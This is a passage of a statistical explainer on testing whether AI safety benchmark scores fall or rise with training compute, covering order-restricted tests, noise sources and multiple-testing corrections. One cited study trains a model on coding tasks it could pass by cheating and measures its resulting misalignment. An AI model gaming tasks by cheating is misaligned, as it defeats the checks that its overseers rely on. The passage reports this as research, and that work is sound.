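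With K runs, the test rejects "never falls" if D exceeds the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with K − ℓ degrees of freedom. If the observed scores never fall, D is zero and the test doesn't reject. The difficult part of the proof is the case where the true scores rise. For a given pattern of pooling, D is the squared length of a vector in the polar cone, so the vector is at an angle of at least 90 degrees to any rise. A rise in the true scores therefore makes large declines less likely relative to small ones, so for each pattern the test is most likely to reject when the true scores are flat.

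The false-rejection rate is at most 5% times the probability that at least one observed score is lower than the one before it. For five equal true scores, this limit is 5% × 119/120, or 4.96%. It can be as low as 2.5% when only one step is flat and the others are steep, because about half the time the observed scores then show no drop. To bring the rate closer to 5%, Al Mohamad and colleagues multiply the 5% by K!/(K! − 1), where K is the number of runs. This lowers the threshold for one degree of freedom to 3.54 with three runs but only to 3.83 with five.

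Cox and Shi (2020), in *Simple Adaptive Size-Exact Testing for Full-Vector and Subvector Inference*, recover all of it. Their test is for economic models that consist of inequalities, and its degrees of freedom are the rank of the active inequalities, meaning the number of linearly independent inequalities that hold as equations in the fit. In a series of scaling runs, this is again K − ℓ. When the rank is one, they replace the 5% with

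β = 2 × 5% × Φ(τ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and τ measures how close the other inequalities are to binding. For each other step j, they compute

τ_j = u g_j/(u u_j − c_j),

and τ is the smallest result. Here g_j is the fitted rise at step j, u and u_j are the standard errors of the observed change at the pooled step and at step j, and c_j is the covariance between those two changes.

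In the running example, u and every u_j are √8, or 2.83 points. Each step next to the pooled pair shares a run with it, so their covariance is −4. The last step shares no run with the pair, so their covariance is zero.

| Step | Fitted rise | Covariance | τ_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 to run 2 | 5.5 | −4 | 1.30 |
| Run 3 to run 4 | 6.5 | −4 | 1.53 |
| Run 4 to run 5 | 3 | 0 | 1.06 |

The smallest τ_j is 1.06, and Φ(1.06) is 0.856, so β is 8.6%. This lowers the threshold to about 2.96. If every other step were extremely steep, β would reach 10% and the threshold would fall to 2.71, which is 1.645 squared. The test would then be the ordinary one-sided comparison of runs 2 and 3, which is the most powerful test when no other step could plausibly be a fall. Cox and Shi prove that the refined test's false-rejection rate never exceeds 5% under the null hypothesis and is exactly 5% when all the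 inequalities bind.

They also allow the inequalities to have a constant on one side. A developer could therefore test whether the score drops by more than, say, 2 points at any step. The region defined by these inequalities is no longer a cone.

The developer could reject "never falls" because of a drop between runs 2 and 3 only if it exceeded 7.8 points with the mixture, 5.5 with the conditional test or 4.9 with the refinement. The observed drop of 3 points is too small for any of them. But the conditional test's thresholds for three and four degrees of freedom, 7.81 and 9.49, are higher than the mixture's 7.66, so the mixture is better at detecting a decline that runs through most of the series. In simulations with three means, Al Mohamad and colleagues found that their test gained up to 11 percentage points of power in some cases and lost up to 7 in others.

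All three tests are exact only if the errors are normal and the analyst knows their covariance matrix, though the true scores can be unknown. For a matrix estimated from the data, Cox and Shi prove only that the error rate approaches the stated level as the sample grows. Whether benchmark scores come close enough to meeting the conditions for exactness depends on which sources of noise their standard errors include.

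### When the noise level is unknown

If a developer doesn't know how much scores vary between training runs, the flatness test can still use the ratio F/(D + F) with one run at each compute level, provided the errors are normal and independent with equal variance. With five runs, the weights in the table give a critical ratio of about 0.947. The ratio in the running example is 0.969, so the test still rejects flatness, but the p-value rises from about 2 in 100 million to 0.037. The earlier p-value was so much smaller mainly because the standard error was known to be 2 points.

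The decline test needs more than one run per compute level, because with single runs, large random errors can look just like real rises and falls. Suppose the developer trains two models at each of five compute levels and uses the average score at each level. The two scores in each pair differ only because of noise, so the five pairs give a variance estimate with five degrees of freedom. Al Mohamad and colleagues extend the conditional test to this case by replacing the chi-squared distribution with the F distribution, which allows for error in the estimated variance.

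The analyst computes D with the estimated variance, divides it by K − ℓ, and compares the result with an F distribution with K − ℓ and five degrees of freedom. If one inequality binds, the threshold for D rises from 3.84 to 6.61. If all four bind, it rises from 9.49 to about 20.8. A third model at each level would double the degrees of freedom for the variance and lower the threshold for one binding inequality to 4.96. The false-rejection rate stays at or below 5% at these sample sizes if the errors are normal, the variance estimate is independent of the averages, and the covariance matrix is known apart from a common factor, which here means equal noise at every level.

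In *Testing Convex Hypotheses on the Mean of a Gaussian Vector*, Baraud, Huet and Laurent (2005) divide the observations into consecutive blocks and compare every earlier block's average with every later one's, which avoids computing a projection. With two runs per level and one block per level, each comparison is a t-statistic for a fall, the difference between two averages divided by its estimated standard error. The test takes the largest of these, then repeats the comparison with wider blocks, which can reveal a gradual decline that isn't obvious between any two single levels.

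Taking the maximum over so many comparisons would normally produce too many false alarms. To prevent this, Baraud and colleagues simulate the whole procedure on pure noise and set the thresholds so that the chance of any false alarm is 5%. They prove that the highest false-alarm rate over all never-falling functions and all noise levels is exactly 5% at any fixed sample size. Their test for convexity has the same guarantee. Both tests require independent normal errors with a common variance, and more observations than blocks.

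That last condition makes the test unsuitable for five single runs. The paper usually uses half as many blocks as observations, rounded down. If the developer did the same, there would be two blocks, and the test would compare the average of runs 1 and 2 with the average of runs 3 to 5. It would find no fall in the running example, and would probably miss even a deep dip at run 3 if the last two runs scored well.

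### Critical values from the bootstrap

All the decline thresholds based on equal true scores are cautious when the true scores clearly rise. Fang and Seo (2019), in *A Projection Framework for Testing Shape Restrictions That Form Convex Cones*, reduce this caution by using a less extreme comparison. For any fraction λ between 0 and 1, the argument for the least favourable case also gives

D(θ + N) ≤ D(λθ + N) ≤ D(N),

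because each step to the left adds a non-negative multiple of θ, which is in the cone. The right-hand side leads to the cautious threshold. The left-hand side would give the ideal one, but its distribution depends on the unknown θ. Fang and Seo use the middle. They shrink the estimated scores towards zero, add noise simulated by a bootstrap, which approximates sampling error by resampling or reweighting the data, and measure the distance to the cone.

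The amount of shrinkage is a tuning parameter. With too little shrinkage, errors in the estimated scores distort the threshold, while total shrinkage brings back the least favourable case. Fang and Seo propose a rule for choosing the amount from the data. They prove that the false-rejection rate is correct in the limit as the sample grows and the retained fraction λ goes to zero more slowly than the estimation error. This result covers many problems with no exact solution, such as testing whether an entire regression curve is monotone.

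Whether a large-sample approximation is accurate for scaling runs depends on what is being sampled. If the true scores are those of five particular trained models, the sample is the questions, and several hundred per model may make the approximation reasonably accurate. If the true scores are averages over repeated training, the sample must also include training runs, and one or two per compute level are far too few to rely on the approximation. In that case, the mixture and conditional tests are preferable if their assumptions hold, because simulation can verify their error rates at the actual number of runs.

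More recent work has the same limitation. Canen and Song (2025), in *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight*, adapt the conditional test to weights that must be non-negative and add up to one. Their method needs no simulation or tuning parameter, but its guarantee is asymptotic. Lee, Bhattacharya and Subba Rao (2026), in *Statistical inference for boundary constrained parameters*, derive large-sample mixtures for a broad class of constrained estimates. Those mixtures depend on unknown quantities when the analyst's loss function is not a correctly specified likelihood, so Lee and colleagues also simulate critical values.

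### Can another test beat the likelihood ratio test?

A test with a correct error rate can still have less power than another test. In the 1980s, statisticians began to find testing problems involving ordered means in which another test has the same maximum false-rejection rate as the likelihood ratio test and more power against every alternative. Menendez and Salvador (1991), in *Anomalies of the Likelihood Ratio Test for Testing Restricted Hypotheses*, credit Warrack and Robertson with the first example, in which the better test does not use some of the information in the model. Menendez, Rueda and Salvador (1992), in *Dominance of Likelihood Ratio Tests under Cone Constraints*, gave a general condition under which the likelihood ratio test is dominated in this way.

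Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor's New Tests*, replied that the rival tests are flawed. One of their examples is a test of whether two means are both positive, with independent errors. At the 5% level, the likelihood ratio test requires each observed mean to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. This is a minimum test, like one that requires each step in a series to be significant on its own. If both true means are zero, it gives a false positive only 0.25% of the time. In 1989, Roger Berger used the gap between 0.25% and 5% to enlarge the rejection region while keeping the false positive rate from ever exceeding 5%. The larger region necessarily increased the power everywhere.

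But one of Berger's tests can lead to the conclusion that both means are positive when both observed means are negative. Perlman and Wu consider that absurd, since such data fit the null hypothesis better than the alternative. They add that a larger rejection region raises the false rejection rate throughout the null hypothesis, even if the maximum rate stays at 5%. They think the purpose of a test is to assess evidence, and that greater power at the same nominal level doesn't necessarily make a test better for that.

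The disagreement is partly about what a test is for. Perlman and Wu quote Berger and Jason Hsu as believing that size, power and unbiasedness "are more fundamental than 'intuition'". A regulator that will apply one fixed rule to thousands of models can reasonably prioritize long-run error rates, but a developer interpreting one set of five scores has more reason to side with Perlman and Wu. They concede that the likelihood ratio test can also fail, and describe a problem with three possible outcomes in which its power is 40%, lower than its false-rejection rate of 50%.

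The best-known anomalies have limited relevance to the flatness and decline tests. Warrack and Robertson's example has "oblique" hypotheses, meaning two cones at an awkward angle. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests for a Class of Non-Oblique Hypotheses*, Hu and Wright prove that hypotheses can't be oblique when one of the two regions is a linear space that contains the other or is contained in it. Both tests meet this condition, because the flat sequences form such a space, as does the set of all possible sequences. In the examples that Perlman and Wu discuss, the false-rejection rate only approaches its maximum as a parameter goes to an extreme, whereas in the decline test it reaches the maximum at equal true scores, an ordinary member of the null hypothesis. Wei and colleagues describe the known cases of domination as isolated.

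The objection is stronger when the covariance matrix is completely unknown. *Towards a unified theory for testing statistical hypothesis* (2024 version) reports that the likelihood ratio test of whether several means are all zero or all non-negative is then biased, meaning that it sometimes rejects a false null hypothesis less often than a true one. A test against a wider alternative has more power. Perlman and Wu, who had examined the same problem, withdrew their support for a conditional test they had recently proposed. The boundary of that test's rejection region was discontinuous, so they suspected that some other test would have lower error rates overall.

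The conditional test for decline has a similar discontinuity, so a lower safety score can remove the evidence of a decline. Suppose the five scores were 69, 77, 71, 75 and 84, each with a standard error of 2. Only runs 2 and 3 are out of order, so D is 4.5. This exceeds the threshold of 3.84, so the test rejects "never falls". If run 4 had scored 73 instead of 75, the fit would pool runs 2, 3 and 4. D would rise to 4.67, but the threshold would rise to 5.99, so the test would no longer reject. The refined test has the same problem in this example. The mixture threshold stays at 7.66 whatever the scores are, so a larger D can never turn a rejection into a non-rejection.

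A developer who expects at most one or two isolated dips can reasonably accept this quirk in return for a lower threshold. However, the developer should choose the test before seeing the scores, because running both tests and reporting whichever one rejects would raise the false-rejection rate above 5%.

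## What noise must the standard errors include?

The tests above treat the noise in each score as known. In the running example it is 2 points. The formula behind that figure covers only the noise from choosing about 400 questions and sampling one answer to each. The scores would also have changed if the developer had worded the prompts differently, used another grader, or trained the models with another random seed (the number that sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data).

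If the sources of noise act independently, their variances add. Leaving out interactions, the squared standard error of one score is

s² = σ_Q²/n + σ_A²/(nm) + σ_W²/w + σ_G²/g + σ_T²/R

for n questions, m answers to each, w wordings of the prompt, g graders and R training runs. Each σ² is the variance that a single draw from that source contributes. The first four terms simplify a formula from Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, and the last adds repeated training. Only the first two terms shrink when the developer adds questions.

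### Claims about models and claims about compute

The noise that a standard error must include depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The standard error for the exact questions leaves out the noise from the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. Safety claims are usually about future user requests, so their standard errors must include that noise.

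Even then, the population contains only similar questions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. A decline on one refusal benchmark might therefore not appear on another, and no standard error accounts for that possibility.

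The standard error needs a training term if the claim is about compute, but not if it is only about particular models. A developer choosing whether to release run 2 or run 3 doesn't need to know what other seeds would have produced, so the standard error can include question noise alone if wording and grading add little. But if the claim is that raising compute from 10 to 100 units makes models less safe, the standard error must also include the variance between models trained with the same recipe, because run 3 is just one of many that the recipe could have produced.

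### Questions and answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the mean flip rate between refusing and complying was 19.4% at a temperature of 1 and still 7.8% at a temperature of 0. Judging a prompt by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

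With one answer per question, graded safe or unsafe, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) already includes the noise from random answers, so the analyst shouldn't add it again. Separating it from the noise due to the choice of questions is still useful, because collecting more answers per question reduces only the answer noise. In a worked example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer varies uniformly between questions, and random answers cause two-thirds of the variance. If the same were true of the five runs, their squared standard error of 4 would be 1.33 from questions and 2.67 from answers. Taking four answers per question would cut the answer part to 0.67 and the standard error to 1.4 points. Unlimited answers would reduce the standard error only to 1.15 points.

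Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that answer noise is typically larger than question noise in comparisons of two models, so it is worth sampling several answers to each question. However, the data all came from tests of correctness, not safety.

Repeating each question can't make up for having too few questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports the largest difference in alignment score between any run and one with a higher training loss. This difference was 16 to 17 points with 24 questions, even though the model answered each one 100 times, and 2 to 5 points with more than 200 questions.

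Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. Miller points out that it can round each question's chance of success to 0 or 1, which turns noise from sampling answers into noise from the choice of questions, and repeating the same questions can't remove that. It can also change the average score.

Clustered questions make the usual formula too optimistic. If a test contains five phrasings of each request, a model that refuses one phrasing will probably refuse the others, so the five answers carry less information than five answers to unrelated requests. Miller's correction adds the covariances within clusters:

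s²_clustered = s² + (1/n²) Σ (y_i − ȳ)(y_j − ȳ),

where y_i is the score on question i, ȳ is the average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If every cluster has c questions and their scores have correlation ρ, this multiplies s² by 1 + (c − 1)ρ. For 80 requests with five phrasings each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and the standard error rises from 2 points to 3.5. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller measured a standard error of 1.34 points with the correction and 0.44 without it.

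### Prompt wording and graders

Most safety evaluations use another AI model to grade the answers. Messing used three graders to score 141 responses from four models on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between graders over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, but its interaction with the grader contributed 12.4%. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the full ones. Using three wordings and three graders would roughly halve the full standard error on AILuminate, at nine times the cost.

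These percentages apply to the level of a score, but much of the grader's error cancels when the developer compares runs scored by the same grader. If a strict grader takes 5 points off each of the five scores, the decline statistic D doesn't change.

More generally, suppose the grader marks a share a of safe answers as unsafe and a share b of unsafe answers as safe. If a model's true share of safe answers is p, its expected score is

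b + (1 − a − b)p.

With a and b both at 5%, true scores of 70 and 80 become 68 and 77. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same as long as a + b is less than 1.

The order of the expected scores is no longer guaranteed if the grader's error rates change with compute. Suppose two runs both have a true score of 75, but the larger model's harmful answers are subtler, so the grader misses 15% of them instead of 5%. The expected scores are 72.5 and 75, a rise of 2.5 points with no change in safety. If the grader instead wrongly marked more of the larger model's safe answers as harmful, it would create a false decline. Messing's breakdown doesn't include this interaction between the grader and the tested model, and adding questions doesn't reduce it. The developer could check for it by having people label a sample of answers from every run.

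Averaging several runs of the grader reduces only part of its noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in single scores came from differences between repeated gradings of the same question, which averaging would reduce. But *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated gradings with a fixed prompt don't reveal error from the wording of the scoring instruction.

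### Differences between training runs

To measure the effect of the seed, researchers train the same model several times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in training loss. Individual answers were much less stable. Models that differed only in their seed had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable benchmarks.

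The available measurements of noise in safety scores mostly come from repeating a late stage of training, which takes much less compute than starting from scratch. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless instructions with five seeds each, then tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the safety score ranged from 18 to 27 across seeds. The range of five normal draws averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so this suggests a standard deviation of roughly 4 points, including some answer noise.

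Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found even larger differences. They used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, then measured how misaligned it became. On a scale where 100 is safest, five runs of one recipe scored between 64 and 75, and four runs of another scored between 45 and 63. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of five and four, and only one puts the five highest scores in the first group. If the recipes make no difference, the chance of this separation is 1/126, or 0.008. This permutation test requires no assumption about the size or shape of the noise.

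Other safety scores vary less. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three training recipes. Seeds of the same recipe differed by at most 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, but by up to 8 points in the rate of refusing harmless requests. *No Safe Dose* (2026) measures how often image generators produce unsafe pictures, using five training seeds for each of two datasets. Its reported shares of variance imply a seed standard deviation of about 0.2 points for one dataset and 2 points for the other. The seed variance at one compute level may therefore be a poor estimate of the variance at another.

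A seed standard deviation of 3 points is plausible for the running example. The standard error for a claim about compute is then √(2² + 3²) = √13, or 3.6 points. The fall from 76 to 73 now gives

D = 3²/(13 + 13) = 0.35,

down from 1.125. The flatness statistic F drops from 35.2 to 10.8, which is still well above its critical value of 5.05. So there is still strong evidence that the scores are not all equal, if they never fall, but the dip is even easier to explain as noise.

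| | Claim about these five models | Claim about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error with 400 questions | 2 | 3.6 |
| D with 400 questions | 1.125 | 0.35 |
| Standard error with 40,000 questions | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| D with 40,000 questions | 112.5 | 0.50 |

*The same five scores, assuming independent errors and a seed standard deviation of 3 points.*

A test with 40,000 questions would give overwhelming evidence that run 3 is less safe than run 2, but still almost no evidence that the extra compute caused the difference.

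One run per compute level isn't enough to estimate the seed variance, even with the answers to individual questions. A training seed shifts the answers to many questions together, as Wang points out, so its effect doesn't average out over questions as answer noise does.

The developer therefore has to repeat some of the training. Two runs at one compute level are almost useless for estimating the noise between runs. If they gave an estimated standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.3 to 96 points. Two runs at each of the five levels would narrow it to between 1.9 and 7.4 points, if the noise is normal and equally large at every level. When the repeated runs answer the same questions, the differences between them already include answer noise, so the analyst shouldn't add it again.

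An approach that takes less compute is to measure how much the score varies between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, both kinds of noise correlated strongly with the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer with single runs could use that variation as a rough guide. But a strong correlation doesn't mean that checkpoint variation is as large as the noise between runs, and the benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and code, not safety. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which also doesn't measure safety, puts training variance at roughly twice the usual sampling variance. In the running example, training variance would then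 be 8, or a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

### When all the models answer the same questions

The analyst can estimate how strongly shared questions correlate the runs' errors. The covariance between the scores of runs j and k is approximately

V_jk = (1/n²) Σ (y_ij − Y_j)(y_ik − Y_k),

where y_ij is run j's score on question i, Y_j is its average, and the sum runs over the n questions. These values fill the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix V used in the projection.

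The correlation usually makes comparisons more precise. Wang found that, on many tests of correctness, the variance of the difference between two models is about the same as the variance of one model alone. That implies a correlation of about 0.5. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, using the same questions reduced the standard error of a typical difference from 6 points to 4. Averaging over repeated answers as well reduced it to between 1 and 2. (A negative correlation would make comparisons less precise, but it is unlikely when models find the same questions hard.)

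If every pair of runs has the same correlation ρ and the standard errors are equal, the isotonic fit and the critical values stay the same, and both statistics grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 therefore doubles D to 2.25, still far below its critical value.

Sharing questions helps much less when the claim is about compute. Separate training runs have independent seeds, so the seed variance of 9 goes only on the diagonal of V. The diagonal entries are then 13 and the others are 2, which gives D = 9/(2 × (13 − 2)) = 0.41, compared with 0.35 for separate questions.

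### Where the normal approximation fails

The critical values also assume normal errors, which is a poor approximation for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with true scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Miller's correction for clusters didn't fix this shortfall in small samples, but a Bayesian model of the clusters did.

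The standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 0 or 100, even in larger tests. Suppose a model answers 0.5% of harmful requests unsafely, so its true score is 99.5. There is a 13% chance that it gives no unsafe answers on a 400-question test. Its observed score is then 100, and the formula gives a standard error of zero. In a series of five such models, this would happen to at least one about half the time. That model's score would get infinite weight in the projection, and the isotonic fit would have to pass exactly through 100.

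For a single score, exact binomial calculations avoid this. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact test would not reject. With no unsafe answers in 400, its upper limit is the rate r at which (1 − r)^400 = 0.025, or 0.92%, so the true score could be as low as 99.1. Bowyer and colleagues consider this interval wider than necessary and recommend the Wilson interval, which adjusts the normal formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior.

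An analyst can compare two runs on the same questions with a sign test, which counts only the questions where one model was safe and the other was not. Suppose run 2 gives no unsafe answers and run 3 gives four. If the models are equally safe, the chance that all four disagreements go against run 3 is 1/2⁴, or 6.3%, so the result isn't significant at the 5% level. The normal approximation gives 2.2%. Part of this gap arises because exact tests are conservative when counts are small. Bowyer and colleagues find that Fisher's exact test, the usual choice when the models answer separate questions, is conservative in the same way.

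For a whole series, the analyst can replace D with a likelihood ratio for counts. If run k gives h_k safe answers to n_k questions and its isotonic fit, as a proportion, is f_k, the statistic is

D_B = 2 Σ [h_k log(h_k/(n_k f_k)) + (n_k − h_k) log((n_k − h_k)/(n_k(1 − f_k)))].

The fit weights each run by its number of questions, and any term with a count of zero is zero, so a score of 100 causes no problem. In the running example, D_B is 0.95 instead of 1.125 because the actual standard errors of runs 2 and 3 are closer to 2.2 points than to 2.

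To find a critical value, the analyst simulates many series of binomial counts with equal true scores, repeats this for a range of possible scores, and takes the highest 95th percentile of the test statistic. The earlier proof that equal scores are the least favourable case doesn't apply, because it requires the noise to be the same at every true score, and binomial noise shrinks near 100. The analyst should therefore simulate some rising series too, to check that they don't produce more false rejections. If the models share questions, the simulation has to reproduce the correlation between their answers. For a claim about compute, it also has to draw a new seed effect for every run.

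## Can a test show that safety rises at every step?

In the running example, the decline test doesn't reject the hypothesis that the true scores never fall, and the flatness test firmly rejects the hypothesis that they are all equal. Even together, these results don't support the claim that safety rises with every increase in compute.

### When the decline test does not reject

The observed fall from 76 to 73 is 1.06 standard errors from both no fall and a fall of 6 points. The scores fit both equally well, and the test retains "never falls" only because that was its null hypothesis.

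Medical statisticians face the same problem when they compare a new treatment with an established one. Wellek and Blettner, in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*, explain that a negative result in an ordinary test does not prove two treatments equivalent. Romano and Wolf left every test with a monotone null hypothesis out of their comparison for the same reason. Excluding these tests makes sense if the aim is to establish a rise. The decline test suits a developer looking for signs of trouble, because rejecting its null hypothesis is evidence that safety fell.

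A graph with error bars can lead to the same mistake. An earlier study of earnings and schooling treated a rising relationship as consistent with the data because a rising curve fitted inside the 95% confidence band. Zhao and Kaplan (2025), in *Multiple Testing of a Function's Monotonicity*, object that a rising curve can fit inside a wide enough band even if every estimate is lower than the one before.

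### When the flatness test rejects

Suppose three runs score 60, 85 and 75, each with a standard error of 2. The isotonic fit is 60, 80 and 80, the common mean is 73.3, and the flatness statistic is

F = (13.33² + 6.67² + 6.67²)/4 = 66.7.

The test statistic is far above 3.82, the critical value for three runs, so the test strongly rejects equal scores. Yet the score falls by 10 points at the last step, from 85 to 75, which is 3.5 standard errors of the difference. The test rejects equal scores because of the earlier rise from 60 to 85, and it assumes without checking that the true scores never fall.

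Running the decline test as well would detect this fall, because D is 12.5, above its critical value of 4.58. But both tests could miss a smaller fall. If the third run had scored 80, F would be even larger, at 84.4, and D would be only 3.1. The developer would then reject flatness and find no significant decline, even though the observed score fell 5 points at the last step.

Colombi and Forcina (2014), in *Testing order restrictions in contingency tables*, combine the two statistics in one procedure with three possible conclusions: the values are equal, they follow the expected order, or they break it. The analyst can conclude that the values follow the order only if F is large and D is small. A tuning parameter determines how small D must be.

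The conclusion can depend heavily on that parameter. In data on a treatment for brain haemorrhage, where F was 7.89 and D was 1.75, the most lenient setting supported the expected order, but every stricter setting Colombi and Forcina tried led to the conclusion that the data broke it. The running example is just as sensitive. With their error rates (2% for wrongly concluding that the scores rise and 3% for wrongly concluding that they break the order), D can be at most about 1.4 at a middle setting and 0.8 at the strictest. The observed D of 1.125 is within the first limit but exceeds the second.

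Those error rates also apply only when all the true scores are equal. If the true score fell by a negligible amount between runs 2 and 3 and rose steeply at every other step, the procedure at the middle setting would wrongly report a steady rise almost nine times out of ten. To limit that error, the null hypothesis has to include every series with at least one step that doesn't rise.

### Making "some step does not rise" the null hypothesis

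Patton and Timmermann proposed a test that seems able to show a rise at every step, but its two hypotheses leave out a series that mostly rises and sometimes falls. They compute a t-statistic for each step and take the smallest. The null hypothesis is that every step is flat or falling, and the alternative is that every step rises.

Romano and Wolf simulated a series in which nine steps rose and the tenth was flat, and the test wrongly found a steady rise up to about 70% of the time. The test's critical value comes from the case where all ten steps are flat. In that case, the smallest t-statistic is large only if all ten are large by chance, so the critical value is low. When nine steps really do rise, only the tenth t-statistic has to exceed it by chance.

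The problem is worse with scaling runs. If five true scores are equal and their errors are independent and equally large, the observed scores rise at all four steps in only 1 of 120 series on average. That is much less than 5%, so the critical value has to be negative to bring the false-rejection rate up to 5%. The test could then declare a rise at every step even though one of the observed scores fell. If one true step were flat and the others were steep, the test would wrongly declare a rise at every step more than half the time.

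Sasabuchi (1980), in *A Test of a Multivariate Normal-Mean with Composite Hypotheses*, worked out the likelihood ratio test for a null hypothesis on the boundary of a cone and an alternative in its interior. For scaling runs, the interior contains the series that rise at every step, and the boundary contains those that never fall but have at least one flat step. Berger (1988), in *Uniformly More Powerful Tests for Hypotheses Concerning Linear Inequalities and Normal Means*, extended the null hypothesis to everything outside the interior, including series that fall, and showed that the test stays the same. It is a minimum test, which compares

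T = min (Y_{k+1} − Y_k)/√(s_k² + s_{k+1}²)

with 1.645, the 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution. The analyst declares a rise at every step only if T exceeds that value, so each step has to be significant on its own.

| Step | Observed change | Step statistic | p-value for a rise | p-value for a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 to run 2 | +7 | 2.47 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Run 2 to run 3 | −3 | −1.06 | 0.856 | 0.144 |
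| Run 3 to run 4 | +8 | 2.83 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Run 4 to run 5 | +3 | 1.06 | 0.144 | 0.856 |

In the running example, T is −1.06, so the test doesn't show a rise at every step. The overall p-value is 0.856, the largest of the four steps' p-values for a rise. Even without the dip, the scores would have failed the test because the last step is too small.

The minimum test doesn't need the stricter threshold that analysts usually apply to each test when they run several. If the null hypothesis is true, at least one step doesn't rise. The analyst can wrongly reject the null only if that step tests as significant, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other three steps to be significant can only make rejection harder. This argument works for any number of steps and any correlation between them. It also works for small samples if each single-step test is valid. For example, if the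 developer estimates the noise from two training runs at each of five compute levels, the threshold for each step is 2.02, from a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom.

Berger calls this an intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is a union of single-step hypotheses, and the analyst can reject that union only by rejecting every hypothesis in it. If one significant step were enough, each test would need a significance level below 5%. Berger and Senn (2014) discuss this contrast in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple"*.

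### Why the minimum test is so strict

With a standard error of 2 points per score, a step passes only if the score rises by more than 4.65 points. Passing all four steps therefore requires a total rise of more than 18.6 points. The running example gains only 15 points from the first run to the last, so it would have failed even if every step had gained the same amount.

Adding runs between the existing ones makes this even harder, because it divides the same total rise into smaller steps. With nine runs of the same precision, the observed score would have to rise by more than 37 points overall. A developer who tests more compute levels within the same range is therefore less likely to pass.

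The test also has little power when the rises are real but modest. If the true score rose by 5 points at every step, each step would have about a 55% chance of being significant. All four would be significant less than 10% of the time, partly because neighbouring steps share a run. If a score comes out too high by chance, the step leading to it looks bigger and the step after it looks smaller.

Colombi and Forcina concede that Sasabuchi's approach fully protects against declaring an order that doesn't hold, but they consider its drawbacks very serious. Those drawbacks are hard to avoid without creating worse ones. Berger notes that, under various conditions, the minimum test is the most powerful of all monotone tests with the same error rate. A test is monotone in this sense if increasing the step statistics never turns a rejection into a non-rejection.

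Berger's more powerful alternative gives up this property. It also rejects when all the step statistics fall within the same narrow band, such as the one from 0.25 to 0.39. With three runs, step statistics of 0.3 and 0.3 would establish two rises, but 0.3 and 3 would not. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed more powerful tests for any known covariance matrix. A safety claim that becomes weaker when a score improves would be difficult to justify, so the strict test is the better choice here.

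Besides being strict, the minimum test is designed to establish a rise at every step, whereas the claim that safety never falls allows flat stretches. A series of models that all score 99 would satisfy the claim but would almost never pass the test. Romano and Wolf write that it isn't clear how to set up a test that would establish the weaker claim. This is difficult because a flat step and a tiny fall look the same in noisy data. A developer can avoid the problem by making a claim about individual steps or by tolerating a small drop.

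### Finding the steps that rise

Zhao and Kaplan test each step separately rather than giving one verdict on the whole series. They first test the null hypothesis that the score doesn't fall at a given step, so a rejection shows a fall. They then test the null hypothesis that the score doesn't rise, so a rejection shows a rise. In each direction, they limit the familywise error rate, the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis.

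Testing several steps requires a correction, since every step is another chance to make a mistake. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of steps. With four steps, each p-value must be at most 1.25%, so the step statistic must be at least 2.24. In the running example, the first and third steps pass, with statistics of 2.47 and 2.83. The last step doesn't, and neither does the fall at the second step, whose p-value is 14.4%.

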